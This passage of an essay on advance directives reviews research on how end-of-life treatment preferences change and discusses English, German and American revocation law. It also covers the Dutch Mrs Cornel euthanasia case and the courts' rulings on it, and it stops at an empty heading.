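Pallimed's *Changing treatment preferences over time; Neuropathy review* (2007) describes a study that interviewed about 180 older people with cancer, heart failure or lung disease at least every four months for up to three years. All of them were cognitively intact. Etkind and colleagues included people with cognitive impairment, and 19 of the 82 who answered had some. Another eight people agreed to take part but needed someone else to respond for them, and none of the eight could answer the questions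 about preferences.

In their Dutch study, Van Wijmen and colleagues had no information about how respondents' lives ended, although wishes may change most when death is close. They cite research by Bischoff and colleagues in which 37% of patients near the end of life changed their code status, the instruction about whether staff should try to resuscitate them.

The studies can help to estimate whether a directive still matched its author's wishes when she lost capacity, but not whether she would want the same thing a year into dementia, or whether a new wish then would be a considered change of mind. This hardly matters for Dworkin, because he counts only changes of mind made with capacity, and those are the ones researchers have measured. But a 92% rate of agreement among people with capacity is of very little use to Dresser and Jaworska in judging a case like Margo's.

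## Why preferences change and whether people notice

A doctor with an old directive needs to know how the patient's wishes may have changed since she signed it. They may have shifted for a few weeks after an operation and then gone back, in which case the directive still reflects what she wants. Or she may have come to want something different without realising it, and so never thought to rewrite the directive.

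### After a stay in hospital

The clearest evidence of a temporary change comes from researchers who interviewed 401 people over 65 three times, a year apart. At each interview, participants said how much they would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in four serious illnesses. Of those who spent more than 48 hours in hospital during the study, 88 gave an extra interview, on average two weeks after going home.

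At the extra interview, participants wanted less treatment than they had before going into hospital. By the next annual interview, several months later, they wanted nearly as much as before. The dip was larger for resuscitation and artificial feeding than for less invasive treatments, and annual interviews alone would have missed it. Medical Xpress' *End-of-life preferences appear to remain stable as health declines* (2008) reports that the doctors surveyed by Wittink and colleagues showed little change as their health declined. One reason may be that the surveys were three years apart.

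Only people who had been in hospital gave the extra interview, so the researchers could not compare them with healthy people interviewed at the same point. Still, the extra interview alone seems unlikely to have caused the fall and recovery.

The patients may have wanted less treatment because they had just seen what it involves, or because they were weak and miserable. If they had learned something, the change would probably have lasted, so the fact that it didn't suggests that it had more to do with how they felt. But they may also have forgotten how unpleasant the hospital was.

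A patient's view just after a hospital stay is plausibly the better guide for an instruction about a few days on a ventilator, since a directive takes effect when its author is ill and the patient now knows more about what that treatment involves. This is much less plausible for an instruction about dementia, because a patient doesn't learn what dementia is like from a week in hospital with pneumonia.

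### Mood and understanding

*Current negative mood encourages changes in end-of-life treatment decisions* (2010) reports an experiment on how mood affects these choices. The experimenters put participants in a good or bad mood, then asked whether they would accept treatments in imaginary situations, such as tube feeding while in a coma. Four weeks later, the experimenters induced either the same mood or the opposite one, and participants decided again and tried to recall their first decisions. Those in a bad mood at the second session changed more decisions than those in a good mood, and misremembered more of their earlier ones.

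The experimenters controlled the moods, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a survey. But it shows that a bad mood makes people less consistent, not that it makes them want less treatment. A mood induced in an experiment is also a poor substitute for weeks of depression during a serious illness.

Evidence from real patients is thin. In their 2025 review, Murali and colleagues also looked for characteristics of the patients who changed.

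| Factor | Studies that examined it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer well-being | 2 | Fewer changes in one study, more in the other |
| Recent hospital stay | 1 | More patients switched to wanting to die at home |
| Psychological distress | 1 | More switches, both towards dying at home and away from it |
| Hopelessness | 1 | More patients moved towards quality of life over length |
| Depression | 1 | Linked to changes in goals, in no stated direction |
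| Understanding of prognosis | 4 | In three studies, patients with a poor understanding changed more |
| Age | 9 | No association |

The first three rows concern where patients wanted to die, which may have little to do with whether they want a ventilator. Understanding of prognosis has the most support, but two of its three positive results come from the Singapore heart failure trial. In one of those two, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive care.

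There are few studies of why preferences change, and most could show only correlations, so Murali and colleagues go too far in calling health, emotions and prognostic understanding "key drivers" of change. A change in preferences could instead affect prognostic understanding, for instance if a patient who has begun to want more treatment finds it harder to accept that she is dying.

### Changes that people do not notice

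Living will forms usually include a reminder that people can update them, but the reminder works only if people know that their wishes have changed. Scoop's *False memories and end-of-life treatment decisions* describes a 2008 study in which Stefanie Sharman, Maryanne Garry and colleagues tested whether people notice such changes. They asked more than 400 people over 65 which life-sustaining treatments they would want if seriously ill. Twelve months later, they asked again, and also asked what each person had said the first time.

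About a third of the participants had changed their wishes. In 75% of these cases, they wrongly remembered their original view as matching the new one. The participants' potential surrogates, who would make decisions for them if they lost capacity, were even less aware of the changes, with false memories in 86% of cases.

Out of 100 such participants, about 33 changed their wishes, and 25 of them did so without realising. If the other 67 all remembered correctly, 92 people would say their wishes were the same as a year ago, and 25 of those 92, or 27%, would be wrong. On the same assumptions, surrogates who said that nothing had changed would be wrong only slightly more often, about 30% of the time.

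Some of these false memories may reflect random errors in the first answers. A woman who ticked the wrong box will later report the view she really held, and the researchers will count that as a false memory. If 15 of the 33 apparent changes were mistakes of this kind, 18 changes would be real, 10 of them unnoticed. The share of changes that went unnoticed would then be 56% instead of 75%, which is still over half.

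The mood experiment suggests that people misremember what they used to think because they infer it from what they think now. This would also help explain why nearly everyone in the Dutch study reported no change.

A directive may therefore go unrevised because its author still agrees with it, because she has changed her mind but put off the paperwork, or because she has changed her mind and believes she always held her current view. The document looks the same in all three cases, so it is a mistake to assume that an author who leaves it unrevised is continually reaffirming it.

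People with directives may have more stable wishes than Sharman's participants. Medical Xpress reports that doctors without a directive in the study by Wittink and colleagues were more likely to change their wishes than those with one. This may be because people with firm views are more inclined to write a directive. One study in the 2025 review found no link between earlier planning and changes in preferences, and another found that patients who had already made plans were more likely to change where they wanted to die.

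Unnoticed changes are awkward for Dworkin's view that an earlier refusal stands unless its author changed her mind while competent. Suppose a woman refused ventilators at seventy. At seventy-five she would accept one, and thinks she always would have. The only reason she hasn't cancelled her refusal is that she doesn't realize she has changed her mind. If she then loses capacity, enforcing the refusal would hardly respect her autonomy, since it isn't what she wanted when she was last competent. But nobody will know that unless someone asked her beforehand.

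### Which changes should count

A lasting change of values should count against a directive, but a temporary change in preferences usually should not. If a man says "never again" two weeks after an operation and loses capacity the next day, his remark is weak evidence against a directive he wrote carefully when he was well.

This may seem unfair to him, since doctors have to accept a competent patient's refusal even if he makes it in a bad mood. But a patient who refuses a treatment today can often ask for it tomorrow if his mood lifts. Someone who has lost capacity can't reconsider in this way, so it makes sense to want more evidence that his earlier wish was settled.

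The same reasoning applies to the directive itself. If he signed it two weeks after leaving hospital, it may record a temporary change in his preferences, and what he told his daughter the following spring may be his settled view. The date of a directive matters partly because it shows whether the person signed it soon after a hospital stay, as well as how old it is.

How long a change lasts is only a rough test, however. Depression can persist for years without altering what someone thinks is worthwhile. A woman who learns on Monday that her cancer is incurable may decide on Tuesday that she wants no more chemotherapy, and nobody should wait six months to see if she means it, because she has learned something that bears on the decision. A surrogate should ask why the patient changed her mind as well as how long ago, and give most weight to a reason she would probably still have accepted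 when rested and in better spirits.

### Regular review

Sharman and colleagues recommended giving living wills an expiration date to prompt people to review them. A review would catch some of the changes that people don't notice, because they would state their wishes afresh instead of having to realize that the old ones are out of date. They should do this before rereading the old document, or they may just approve what they wrote.

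A date that only prompts a review of a directive is better than one that cancels it, as the date in California's first statute did. If a person's directive lapses the week after she has a stroke, she loses an instruction she probably still agreed with.

It is harder to decide when reviews should happen. Doctors in many American states use a form called a POLST, which contains medical orders about resuscitation and other treatment that take effect immediately. In a 2022 debate on the podcast GeriPal, the geriatrician Rebecca Sudore said that POLST forms were meant to be updated whenever a patient enters or leaves hospital. That is sensible for orders about current care. But a review on leaving hospital may fall near the lowest point of the dip, so a directive meant to last for years would need another review a few months later.

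Many forms are never reviewed. Susan Hickman, who studies the POLST, recalled in the same debate that staff at an Oregon nursing home had followed a resident's form calling for comfort measures only for the seven years it had been on file. Sean Morrison, a palliative care doctor, agreed that regular updating would be ideal but said nobody had shown him that it happens.

### Preparing people to decide at the time

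Morrison wants the effort spent on advance care planning to go elsewhere. In *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* (Morrison, Meier and Arnold, 2021), he and two other doctors argue that planning depends on eight steps that seldom all succeed. The patient has to know what she would want in an imagined future, and clinicians have to draw this out and record it. When she loses capacity, her wishes must be unchanged and a directive or surrogate must be available. The surrogate has to decide as she would have. Clinicians then have to read the documents and discuss them with the surrogate, someone has to honour the wishes, and the health system has to provide the care.

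If each of the eight steps had an independent 90% chance of success, all of them would succeed only 43% of the time. The real odds are somewhat better, because a well-informed surrogate can make up for a missing document.

The trials are the more serious part of the case against planning. Morrison, Meier and Arnold cite five large randomised trials with more than 15,000 participants in total. One trial accounted for 12,479 of them, all nursing home residents. The remaining participants had cancer, heart failure or another serious illness, or were older people in primary care. None of the trials found a meaningful difference between planning and usual care in patients' quality of life, their use of health services or whether their care matched their goals.

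Getting people to write directives is evidently not the main obstacle. *Nursing Roles in Early Integration of Palliative and Supportive Care*, a 2026 review, describes a trial of 672 patients in which 43% of those in a nurse-led programme completed a directive, compared with 18% of the others.

A failure at any of the eight steps could produce these results, so they don't show that changes in preference are the cause. Such changes also make success hard to measure. If a patient changes her goals and gets the care she now wants, researchers who compare that care with the goals she stated a year earlier will count it as a failure.

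Morrison's critics mostly accept that the old forms were disappointing. In *Response to Morrison, Advance Directives/Care Planning*, Montgomery, Hickman and colleagues say they are at least as disappointed as he is in the state of the research, but they reject his conclusion. According to UCSF's *Dr. Sudore and ACP Trialist Group published a Response in JAMA Viewpoint*, Sudore and other researchers who run planning trials replied that planning should prepare people and those close to them to communicate and make decisions. Sudore added in the GeriPal debate that planning makes patients and surrogates more satisfied with communication and eases the burden on surrogates.

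Morrison, Meier and Arnold, like their opponents, favour appointing a proxy in advance, and everyone in the debate agreed that seriously ill people should have the chance to discuss their values and goals. They disagreed about whether to judge hospitals by how much planning they do. Morrison objected that a billing code does not measure the quality of a conversation, while Sudore said that managers at her hospital took no interest in planning until it became a quality measure.

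When a patient can still take part, deciding at the time has the advantage that the doctor can ask what she wants now. When she can't, the decision depends on her surrogate, who may not know what she wants. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of 667 people aged fifty or over in Switzerland, compared what they thought their partners wanted with what the partners said. More than 80% felt they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but the share who were right ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question.

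Trials of ways to help surrogates are at an early stage. *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care* describes a trial of a decision aid for families of nursing home residents with advanced dementia. The aid made no difference after three months to whether families and clinicians agreed on the main goal of care, but there was a difference by nine months or the resident's death. Such agreement doesn't show that either the family or the clinician is right about the patient's wishes.

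*Advance care planning by proxy for residential aged care facility residents*, a 2026 pilot study, found that 21 proxies felt less conflicted about their decisions after structured conversations, though it had no control group. *Protocol for a randomized trial of a scalable, interactive tool*, also from 2026, describes a larger trial planned in seven American hospitals, with 370 critically ill patients who lack capacity. Their surrogates will use a digital tool during the hospital stay and attend regular family meetings. The main outcome is how patient-centred the care is, so even a good result would not show whether surrogates chose what the patient would have wanted.

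Preparing a surrogate does not stop her memory from adjusting to what she believes now, but a written record stays the same. *The development and feasibility study of Multidisciplinary Timely Undertaken Advance Care Planning* argues that clinicians should help record the context of a patient's wishes instead of giving up on planning. If they also kept older versions of the record, a daughter might find that her mother refused ventilators in March, two weeks after leaving hospital, and accepted them in September because she wanted to see a grandchild born. The daughter would then have some basis for deciding which choice her mother meant to last.

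## When a directive stops applying: revocation and unforeseen circumstances

Before following a living will, a doctor has to establish whether its author validly made it, whether she has since withdrawn it, and whether it applies to her current situation. A refusal of ventilators can be valid and never withdrawn, yet still not apply. If a woman wrote it with a permanent coma in mind and now needs a ventilator for two days after an operation, doctors can use one without having to show that she changed her mind.

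### The English rules step by step

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, makes only refusals binding. Doctors must take a written request for treatment into account but need not grant it. Sections 24 to 26 work roughly like this:

1. The author must be at least 18, have capacity and specify the treatment she refuses. Lay language will do.
2. The refusal lapses if she withdraws it while she has capacity, even orally, or if she later gives a proxy power over the same treatment. It also lapses if she does anything else "clearly inconsistent with the advance decision remaining his fixed decision".
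3. The refusal does not apply if she still has capacity, or if the treatment or circumstances are not the ones she specified. Nor does it apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that she failed to anticipate something that would have affected her decision.
4. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must also be in writing, signed and witnessed, with a statement that it applies even if life is at risk.
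5. If the refusal passes all these tests, it has the same effect as if she had capacity and refused today. Doctors may keep her alive while a court resolves any doubt.

A doctor who ignores a binding refusal can be liable. In *Advance Decisions*, the barrister Alex Ruck Keene (2026) describes the case of Brenda Grant. A hospital fed her by tube for 22 months against her directive, and the hospital trust paid her family £45,000.

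A directive that looks perfect can fail at the first step. In 2012 a judge considered a directive signed by a 32-year-old woman with very severe anorexia, which would have prevented doctors from force-feeding her. He said courts should not uphold a refusal of life-sustaining treatment if the evidence that its author had capacity is doubtful. Ruck Keene compares this to the rule for wills, under which the law presumes capacity until somebody raises a proper doubt, and then whoever relies on the document has to prove capacity. He adds that relatives or doctors who merely dislike a refusal should not be able to overturn it by raising spurious doubts.

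Under English law, an advance refusal of treatment doesn't expire automatically. A man with motor neurone disease, known as XB, nearly lost his because it was written on a form downloaded from the internet that had a box marked "valid until". By the time the dispute reached court, that date was days away and XB could no longer make a new refusal. The judge upheld the directive after finding that a professional had filled in the date without asking him.

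### A change of faith

The rule about inconsistent conduct reflects a case from before the Act, *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* (2003). It concerned AE, a young woman who had signed a refusal of blood as a Jehovah's Witness. She later became engaged to a Muslim man and left the Witnesses for Islam, but never revoked the document. When she was too ill to decide for herself, her father asked the court to allow a transfusion. Mr Justice Munby allowed it, because the refusal depended on a faith she no longer held.

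Dworkin could accept this result, since AE changed her mind while she was competent. The rule also helps people who change their minds without revising their directives, but only if the change shows in how they live. There is usually some evidence when someone leaves a religion, but a woman who would now accept a ventilator, and thinks she always would have, probably does nothing that would show a court her view had changed.

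In 2014 another judge reached the opposite result for LM, a gravely ill Jehovah's Witness of 63 who had refused blood while she had capacity. Her condition then became more serious, but according to the Law Society's summary, the judge held that her refusal still applied. Waltham Forest Council (2023) describes what appears to be the same patient under the name Marie. She had apparently left no valid written directive, but a man from her congregation who had known her for forty years told the court that her beliefs had been consistent and that she had taught them to others. The court therefore had better evidence of what LM still believed than there was for AE, even though AE had the better document. LM's worsening illness had no bearing on her reason for refusing blood.

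### Words spoken after capacity is lost

Neither case settles what to do when a patient contradicts her directive after losing capacity. The leading English decision is Mr Justice Poole's judgment in *Re PW* (2021). Mrs W was 80, had Alzheimer's disease and was severely anaemic after bleeding from a stomach tumour. She had signed a refusal of blood in 2001 and kept attending Jehovah's Witness meetings until very recently. She told a geriatrician that she would accept a transfusion to save her life if it was "clean blood". Half an hour later she said that she would refuse one even if she would die without it. Poole decided that she lacked capacity and that her 2001 refusal was no longer valid, and he authorised the transfusion.

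He relied on what she had told the geriatrician and on her earlier conduct. In 2020 she had given her children power over her medical care without mentioning blood, and in 2021 she had asked staff to remove a do-not-resuscitate notice from her records.

This evidence seems too weak to be "clearly" inconsistent with the directive. Mrs W knew that her children were hostile to her religion, and she had chosen not to let them make decisions about life-sustaining treatment, which would fit with her relying on her directive. A Witness can also want resuscitation without wanting blood. As for the two conversations, the geriatrician first noted that she had capacity to refuse and a clear rationale for refusing. He decided only on reflection that the refusal was formulaic and her earlier acceptance more thoughtful.

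Poole also held that wavering may be enough to invalidate a directive, because a decision that somebody keeps going back on is hardly "fixed". But dementia often makes people waver, so on this reading, the illness for which someone wrote a directive can invalidate it.

Other judges have been more protective of directives. Ruck Keene cites a 2016 case in which the judge said, without having to decide the point, that a patient's fleeting remarks in favour of treatment would not have invalidated her refusal. The lawyer Sarah Christie argues in *Advance decisions, dementia and subsequent inconsistent behaviour* (2019) that conduct should cancel a refusal only if the person has capacity. She reasons that the other two ways of cancelling a refusal, withdrawing it and empowering a proxy, both require capacity, and that general words at the end of a list normally take their meaning from the items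 before them. Poole thought conduct without capacity could cancel a refusal, because Parliament mentioned capacity in the rule on withdrawal but not in the rule on conduct.

Christie's reading fits the purpose of the Act better, but she accepts that it would require carers to disregard a contented patient who says she wants to go on living. Christie wants Parliament to settle the matter by adding the words "while they retained capacity".

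A person cannot easily settle this question in her own directive. The woman with anorexia had written that nobody should treat her later behaviour as a change of decision, and the judge would have held this instruction invalid. Munby had already said in *HE* that a directive cannot be irrevocable, any more than a free man can sell himself into slavery. English courts are therefore unlikely to uphold the kind of clause that John Davis's theory relies on, in which someone says that her earlier wish should prevail over a later one.

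### Circumstances the author did not foresee

Such a clause may still be useful under the rule on unforeseen circumstances, which applies when the author failed to anticipate something that would have changed her decision. If a man refused chemotherapy because it would make him miserable for months, and doctors can now treat his cancer with a mild tablet, the rule probably applies. If he refused because he wanted to die of cancer before his dementia advanced, the tablet would not have changed his decision.

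The same test can apply to contentment. Ruck Keene notes that a lawyer could present a patient's later wishes as a circumstance she did not foresee, but warns that this comes close to replacing her autonomy with paternalism. Whether it does depends on her reasons for refusing treatment. If Mrs Black, the happy patient in Walsh's article, refused only because she expected to be miserable, her happiness probably satisfies both parts of the rule, but it makes no difference if her reason did not depend on how she would feel. Writing "even if I seem happy" in her directive would help to prove that she had foreseen being content.

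This is a good answer to the objection that people can't judge a life they haven't lived, because it corrects the author's mistakes by her own standards. But it doesn't help a later self whose standards have changed.

Under section 1827 of the German Civil Code, a proxy or court-appointed guardian must examine whether the patient's written instructions fit her present life and treatment. If they do, the proxy must make sure doctors follow them. If they don't, the proxy decides based on her other wishes about treatment or what she would presumably want, judging from her past statements, convictions and values. According to the explanatory memorandum to the original bill, the proxy should also consider whether the patient's present behaviour shows concrete signs that she no longer wants the directive to apply. Refusing life-saving treatment requires court approval only if the doctor and the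 proxy disagree about her wishes.

Germany and England also differ over what happens when a directive does not fit the patient's situation. In Germany, the proxy tries to reconstruct the patient's own decision. In England, the decision-maker asks what is in her best interests and weighs her past wishes alongside other considerations, including her present wishes and her welfare.

### Who should be able to revoke

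German law lets people revoke a directive at any time and without formality, but the Code does not specify whether they need capacity. American states differ on this. California's Natural Death Act of 1976 let people revoke regardless of their mental state, and Missouri's living will statute has a similar rule. Arkansas lets only a person "having capacity" revoke, according to PocketLaw's *Revocation of designation of agent*.

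The 2023 uniform act takes a middle course. The Utah Legislature's *Revocation*, the section of Utah's version that took effect in January 2026, lets a person revoke a directive by any act that clearly shows she intends to, including a remark to a nurse. She loses this power only if a court or a qualified professional finds that she lacks capacity to revoke, and the professional's finding needs confirmation if she objects to it. The act makes a separate exception for some mental health directives.

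Everyone agrees that making a directive requires capacity. Ruck Keene thinks the threshold for revoking one should be the same, although he admits that instinct might suggest a lower one. A directive takes effect only when its author has lost capacity for the decision, so if people can revoke without capacity, it may fail when it is needed. A Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood all his life might accept it during two days of delirium. Staff and relatives can also encourage a revocation by how they put the question. Mrs W's doctor asked whether she would have blood if it would save her life, and a confused person who wants to be agreeable will probably say yes to that.

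If nobody can revoke a directive without capacity, other patients suffer. Suppose a woman asked in advance for every available treatment, and her proxy has consented to dialysis. She now has dementia, doesn't understand what the machine is for and screams when the nurses bring the needle. The nurses would have to hold her down several times a week to follow her directive. An advance refusal under English law never requires such force, because it only forbids treatment. But it can require doctors to withhold antibiotics from a frightened patient who is begging for them, which may be worse.

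If a patient resists treatment that she requested in advance, doctors should usually stop it, whether or not she has capacity. The main exception is a brief crisis from which she will probably recover and be glad she was treated. If she asks for treatment that she refused in advance, doctors should look for a clear request that she repeats without prompting, and treat her in the meantime. Contentment alone should not count as revocation, because a patient can be content without expressing any view about her directive.

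Treating first can do harm. Doctors can usually stop a treatment later, but they could not undo Brenda Grant's 22 months of treatment, and a Jehovah's Witness may think that a transfusion has done permanent harm. This is a reason to investigate quickly, and to keep a revoked refusal as evidence when the person may not have understood that she was revoking it. In a 2016 judgment that Ruck Keene quotes, Mr Justice Charles said that a court that finds a directive not binding must still consider what the patient loses when it removes her right to decide in advance.

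The uniform act has the advantage of separating capacity to revoke a directive from capacity to choose a treatment. A woman may be unable to compare the risks of surgery but still understand that she signed a directive refusing it and now wants to revoke it. As another safeguard, Illinois lets people who appoint a health-care proxy choose a thirty-day delay before any later revocation takes effect, which gives a passing suspicion time to fade. That delay would not help someone who needs antibiotics tonight.

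### Directives too vague to apply

Many directives fail because nobody can tell what they cover. Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider made this part of their case against living wills in *Enough* (2004), arguing that people often cannot say what they want in situations they cannot foresee, and that no form solves the problem. "No heroic measures" is so broad that it gives a doctor very little guidance. But a form that dealt separately with ten treatments in ten illnesses, each with a good, a poor and an uncertain prognosis, would need 300 answers.

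A letter that Ruck Keene quotes shows how hard it can be to apply a refusal to unforeseen circumstances. Before an operation in 2011, a man known as D refused invasive treatment "only for the purpose of extending a reduced quality of life", by which he meant life in a care home with little or no independence and little hope of "any meaningful recovery". The letter was not binding, because nobody had witnessed it. D then suffered severe and irreparable brain damage, and his wishes about that were fairly clear. But if he had instead survived a stroke, moved to a care home where he enjoyed the company, and needed a feeding tube for two months, his family could have disagreed about what he meant by "meaningful".

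In 2016, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a wish for no life-prolonging measures is not specific enough to be binding on its own, but that naming particular treatments or illnesses can make it specific enough.

One solution is to have a proxy interpret a vague directive. Fagerlin and Schneider largely agree, since they recommend appointing proxies instead of writing living wills. The directive itself may not help the proxy much. In a 2001 study by Peter Ditto, Fagerlin and colleagues, surrogates who had seen a patient's directive predicted the patient's wishes no better than those who had not, even if they had discussed it with the patient. But the study used imaginary cases, and a real proxy has far fewer possibilities to consider because she knows which illness the patient has and which treatments are on offer.

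Proxies also make it easier to evade a directive, because a son who can't bear to lose his mother may decide that her clear refusal doesn't fit her situation. German law sensibly binds the proxy to clear instructions and allows discretion only where the instructions don't cover the situation. English law allows a similar arrangement, but the order of signing matters. A woman's refusal of ventilators binds her daughter if she appointed the daughter first. But if she refuses ventilators and then gives her daughter power over life-sustaining treatment, the refusal stops being binding, even if she meant the daughter to decide only what the refusal didn't cover.

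## Euthanasia on an advance request when the patient seems content or resists

In an advance request for euthanasia, a person asks that a doctor give her lethal drugs at a time when she will no longer have the capacity to ask for them. She is asking much more of doctors than if she refused antibiotics in a living will, which would only require them to leave an illness untreated. Dutch law has allowed such requests for euthanasia since 2002, and one Dutch case has shaped the debate over what a doctor should do if the patient then seems content or resists.

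### A death in a nursing home in The Hague

The patient was a 74-year-old former teacher, whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs Cornel. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's disease. When doctors found in 2012 that she had Alzheimer's too, she signed an advance request on a preprinted form and added a clause about dementia. She asked for euthanasia when she was "still passably conscious" but could no longer live at home with her husband. She definitely did not want to go into an institution. Her doctors were confident that she had capacity.

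In January 2015 she rewrote the start of the clause to ask for euthanasia "when I deem the time is right". Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, notes that she also changed the ending, to euthanasia "at my request". Wijsbek and Nys explain the change by pointing out that the Dutch medical association then required patients to confirm their wish just before receiving the drugs, and that a geriatrician had told her so. This doesn't settle whether she changed the words only to satisfy the rule or liked the idea that somebody would ask her first.

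The form also included a standard clause in which she accepted that a doctor might act on her request even if she would have changed her mind had she been fully conscious. The clause is close to what John Davis calls a resolution preference, although she did not write it herself.

Late in 2015 she often said at home that she wanted to die, "but not now". She never asked her family doctor to perform euthanasia. By January 2016 he judged that she had lost the capacity to make the decision. She entered a nursing home in March, and her husband told its geriatrician, Marinou Arends, about the request.

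Unlike Dworkin's Margo, Mrs Cornel was mostly miserable. She took the other residents for schoolchildren, became upset when they disobeyed her, and hit and bit the staff who intervened. At night she banged on doors looking for her husband. She told the staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. Yet when Arends asked her, on three occasions, whether she should help her die, Mrs Cornel never said yes. Once she replied that this would be going too far. One doctor who saw her thought she seemed cheerful. Arends consulted two independent doctors, the care team and the family, who all agreed that Mrs Cornel was suffering unbearably.

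One morning in April 2016, Arends secretly put a sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee. The family knew about the sedative, but Mrs Cornel did not know that she was about to die. After 45 minutes she was still half awake, so Arends injected more. Mrs Cornel drew back when the drip went in, and half sat up while Arends was giving her the drug that would put her into a coma. According to the official review committee, her relatives then helped hold her down. Wijsbek and Nys write that her son-in-law gently laid her back. Arends first reported that Mrs Cornel had physically resisted, but later said that it could just as well have been a shock reaction. An anaesthetist agreed that it was a reflex.

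### Five rulings

Dutch doctors must report every euthanasia to a regional committee made up of a lawyer, a doctor and usually an ethicist. *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2019) reports that the committees approved 6,120 of the 6,126 cases they reviewed in 2018. Arends's committee accepted that her patient's suffering was unbearable, but found that she should have erred on the side of caution, because the two versions of the clause contradicted each other and death is irreversible. It also found that she should have stopped to consider whether the movements were a refusal, and should not have continued once somebody had to hold Mrs Cornel down.

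Two disciplinary boards also thought the request too ambiguous. They criticised Arends for not trying to tell Mrs Cornel what she was going to do. Arends had said she would have gone ahead even if her patient had said no, because dementia had made such statements meaningless. The first board reprimanded her in 2018, and the appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning in 2019.

Prosecutors then charged her with ending a life on request or, alternatively, with murder, although they asked the court not to punish her. She was the first doctor prosecuted under the Euthanasia Act. On 11 September 2019 the district court in The Hague acquitted her. It reasoned that if Mrs Cornel had to choose the moment herself, her document would only have announced that she might ask for euthanasia later. The court also saw no point in asking a patient to confirm her request when she could not understand the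 question.

The prosecutors accepted this, but the Supreme Court's procurator general brought both cases to the court to clarify the law. On 21 April 2020 the court upheld the acquittal and set aside the appeal board's decision. The Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020) explains that such rulings have no legal consequences for the parties, so the warning to Arends formally stands.

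The court set these conditions for euthanasia in advanced dementia:

- The written request must specifically ask for it in a situation where advanced dementia prevents the patient from expressing her will.
- The doctor may interpret the request by looking at other evidence of what she meant, as well as at the wording.
- She must be suffering unbearably, with no prospect of improvement. The cause is usually a physical illness, but the dementia alone can be enough.
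- The doctor must not go ahead if her words or behaviour show that she is not in the situation she described.
- The doctor should consult two independent colleagues instead of the usual one.

A contented patient like Margo therefore cannot have euthanasia in the Netherlands, however clearly she asked for it. A patient who objects has less protection, because the court held that once she can no longer form a will about the matter, her statements do not automatically withdraw her request. They are still evidence of her condition. If she says "not yet" because she is looking forward to lunch, for example, she may not be suffering unbearably.

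The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) also accepted that unpredictable behaviour can be a reason to medicate the patient beforehand. This is hard to reconcile with the fourth condition, because a sedated patient can show the doctor very little. Arends had at least watched Mrs Cornel for a month before deciding, but sedating a patient so that she cannot resist still removes the last evidence that might have made the doctor stop.

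### Buijsen's criticism and Dutch practice

The Euthanasia Act lets a doctor follow a written request when the patient is "no longer capable of expressing her will". Buijsen points out that, read literally, this covers only people in a deep coma. The Supreme Court rejected that reading, relying on parliamentary papers about twenty years old. It did not mention the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects both life and, within limits, a person's decision about how to die. Buijsen accepts that the court's interpretation may be the best one, but says the court did not show that it is.

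He is right that the court should have discussed those rights. But under the literal reading, hardly anyone would ever qualify, because the Act requires unbearable suffering and a patient in a deep coma presumably doesn't suffer.

Buijsen's criticism of the disciplinary ruling is stronger. A doctor can fall short of her profession's standards without committing a crime, and he asks whether a reasonably skilled doctor would end a patient's life without trying to talk to her about it. Mrs Cornel probably would not have understood, and Arends feared distressing her needlessly. But Arends could have tried once, gently, and stopped if it upset her.

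Euthanasia on an advance request is rare in dementia. Buijsen reports that euthanasia cases involving dementia rose from 42 in 2012 to 162 in 2019, when they made up about 2.5% of all euthanasia cases. Of the 947 cases involving dementia in those eight years, only 14 relied on a written request. The other patients could presumably still request euthanasia themselves.

Many Dutch doctors are unwilling to act on advance requests, and the Act does not oblige them to. Before the trial, 220 of them declared in newspaper advertisements that they would never perform euthanasia on someone unaware of it. Asscher and van de Vathorst write that the prosecution made doctors nervous about much simpler cases. A specialist euthanasia centre began to receive many more requests, including from patients with terminal cancer whose own doctors would once have helped them.

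### Three objections to Mrs Cornel's request

Wijsbek and Nys defend the acquittal against three objections. The first is the someone-else problem, which they answer much as DeGrazia does. They argue that Mrs Cornel was perhaps no longer a person, since she did not recognise herself in the mirror, but she was still the human being whose future had worried her when she wrote her request.

The second is response shift, the possibility that she would come to judge her life by a new standard. The facts strongly support them here, since she had watched her mother's decline and expected to be miserable in a nursing home, and she was. Like Jongsma, they deny that a patient with severe dementia can revise her values. They quote Govert den Hartogh, who contrasts the biblical Saul, who gave up his old values when he became Paul, with a patient whose values "have only disappeared beyond the horizon".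 The comparison suits Mrs Cornel better than Ruth, who still thought it important to see her daughter.

The third objection concerns normative authority, or why the earlier self should decide. Wijsbek and Nys agree with Dworkin that critical interests outlast the ability to reflect on them. But they do not think a doctor would violate Margo's autonomy by declining to give her euthanasia, even if she had once asked for it. They do not need to rank the two kinds of interest in Mrs Cornel's case, because both favoured ending her life. They call the case of the contented patient "a painful dilemma" and leave it unresolved.

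This is convincing about her interests but less so about her will. When Arends asked, Mrs Cornel never agreed to die. Wijsbek and Nys answer that she did not understand what euthanasia was, so nothing she said for or against it counted as a decision. That seems right, and they are fair in applying it also to her daily statements that she wanted to die. But even if her words were not decisions, they can still show how she felt, and they suggest that she was desperately unhappy and also recoiled from being helped to die. Wijsbek and Nys admit some sympathy with people who think that killing a conscious woman without her knowledge "smacks of murder".

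Asscher and van de Vathorst had already taken a more radical position in 2019. They think a doctor morally should follow an advance request even if the patient is not noticeably suffering, although Dutch law forbids it. They argue that nobody can be sure what is good for someone with advanced dementia, and that the person who wrote the request should already have considered that she might be happy. Their first point counts against their position, since uncertainty about whether a cheerful woman would be better off dead is hardly a reason to kill her. The second is more serious, but it is an argument about her authority, so they have to show that this authority extends to having someone else end her life.

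### Canada

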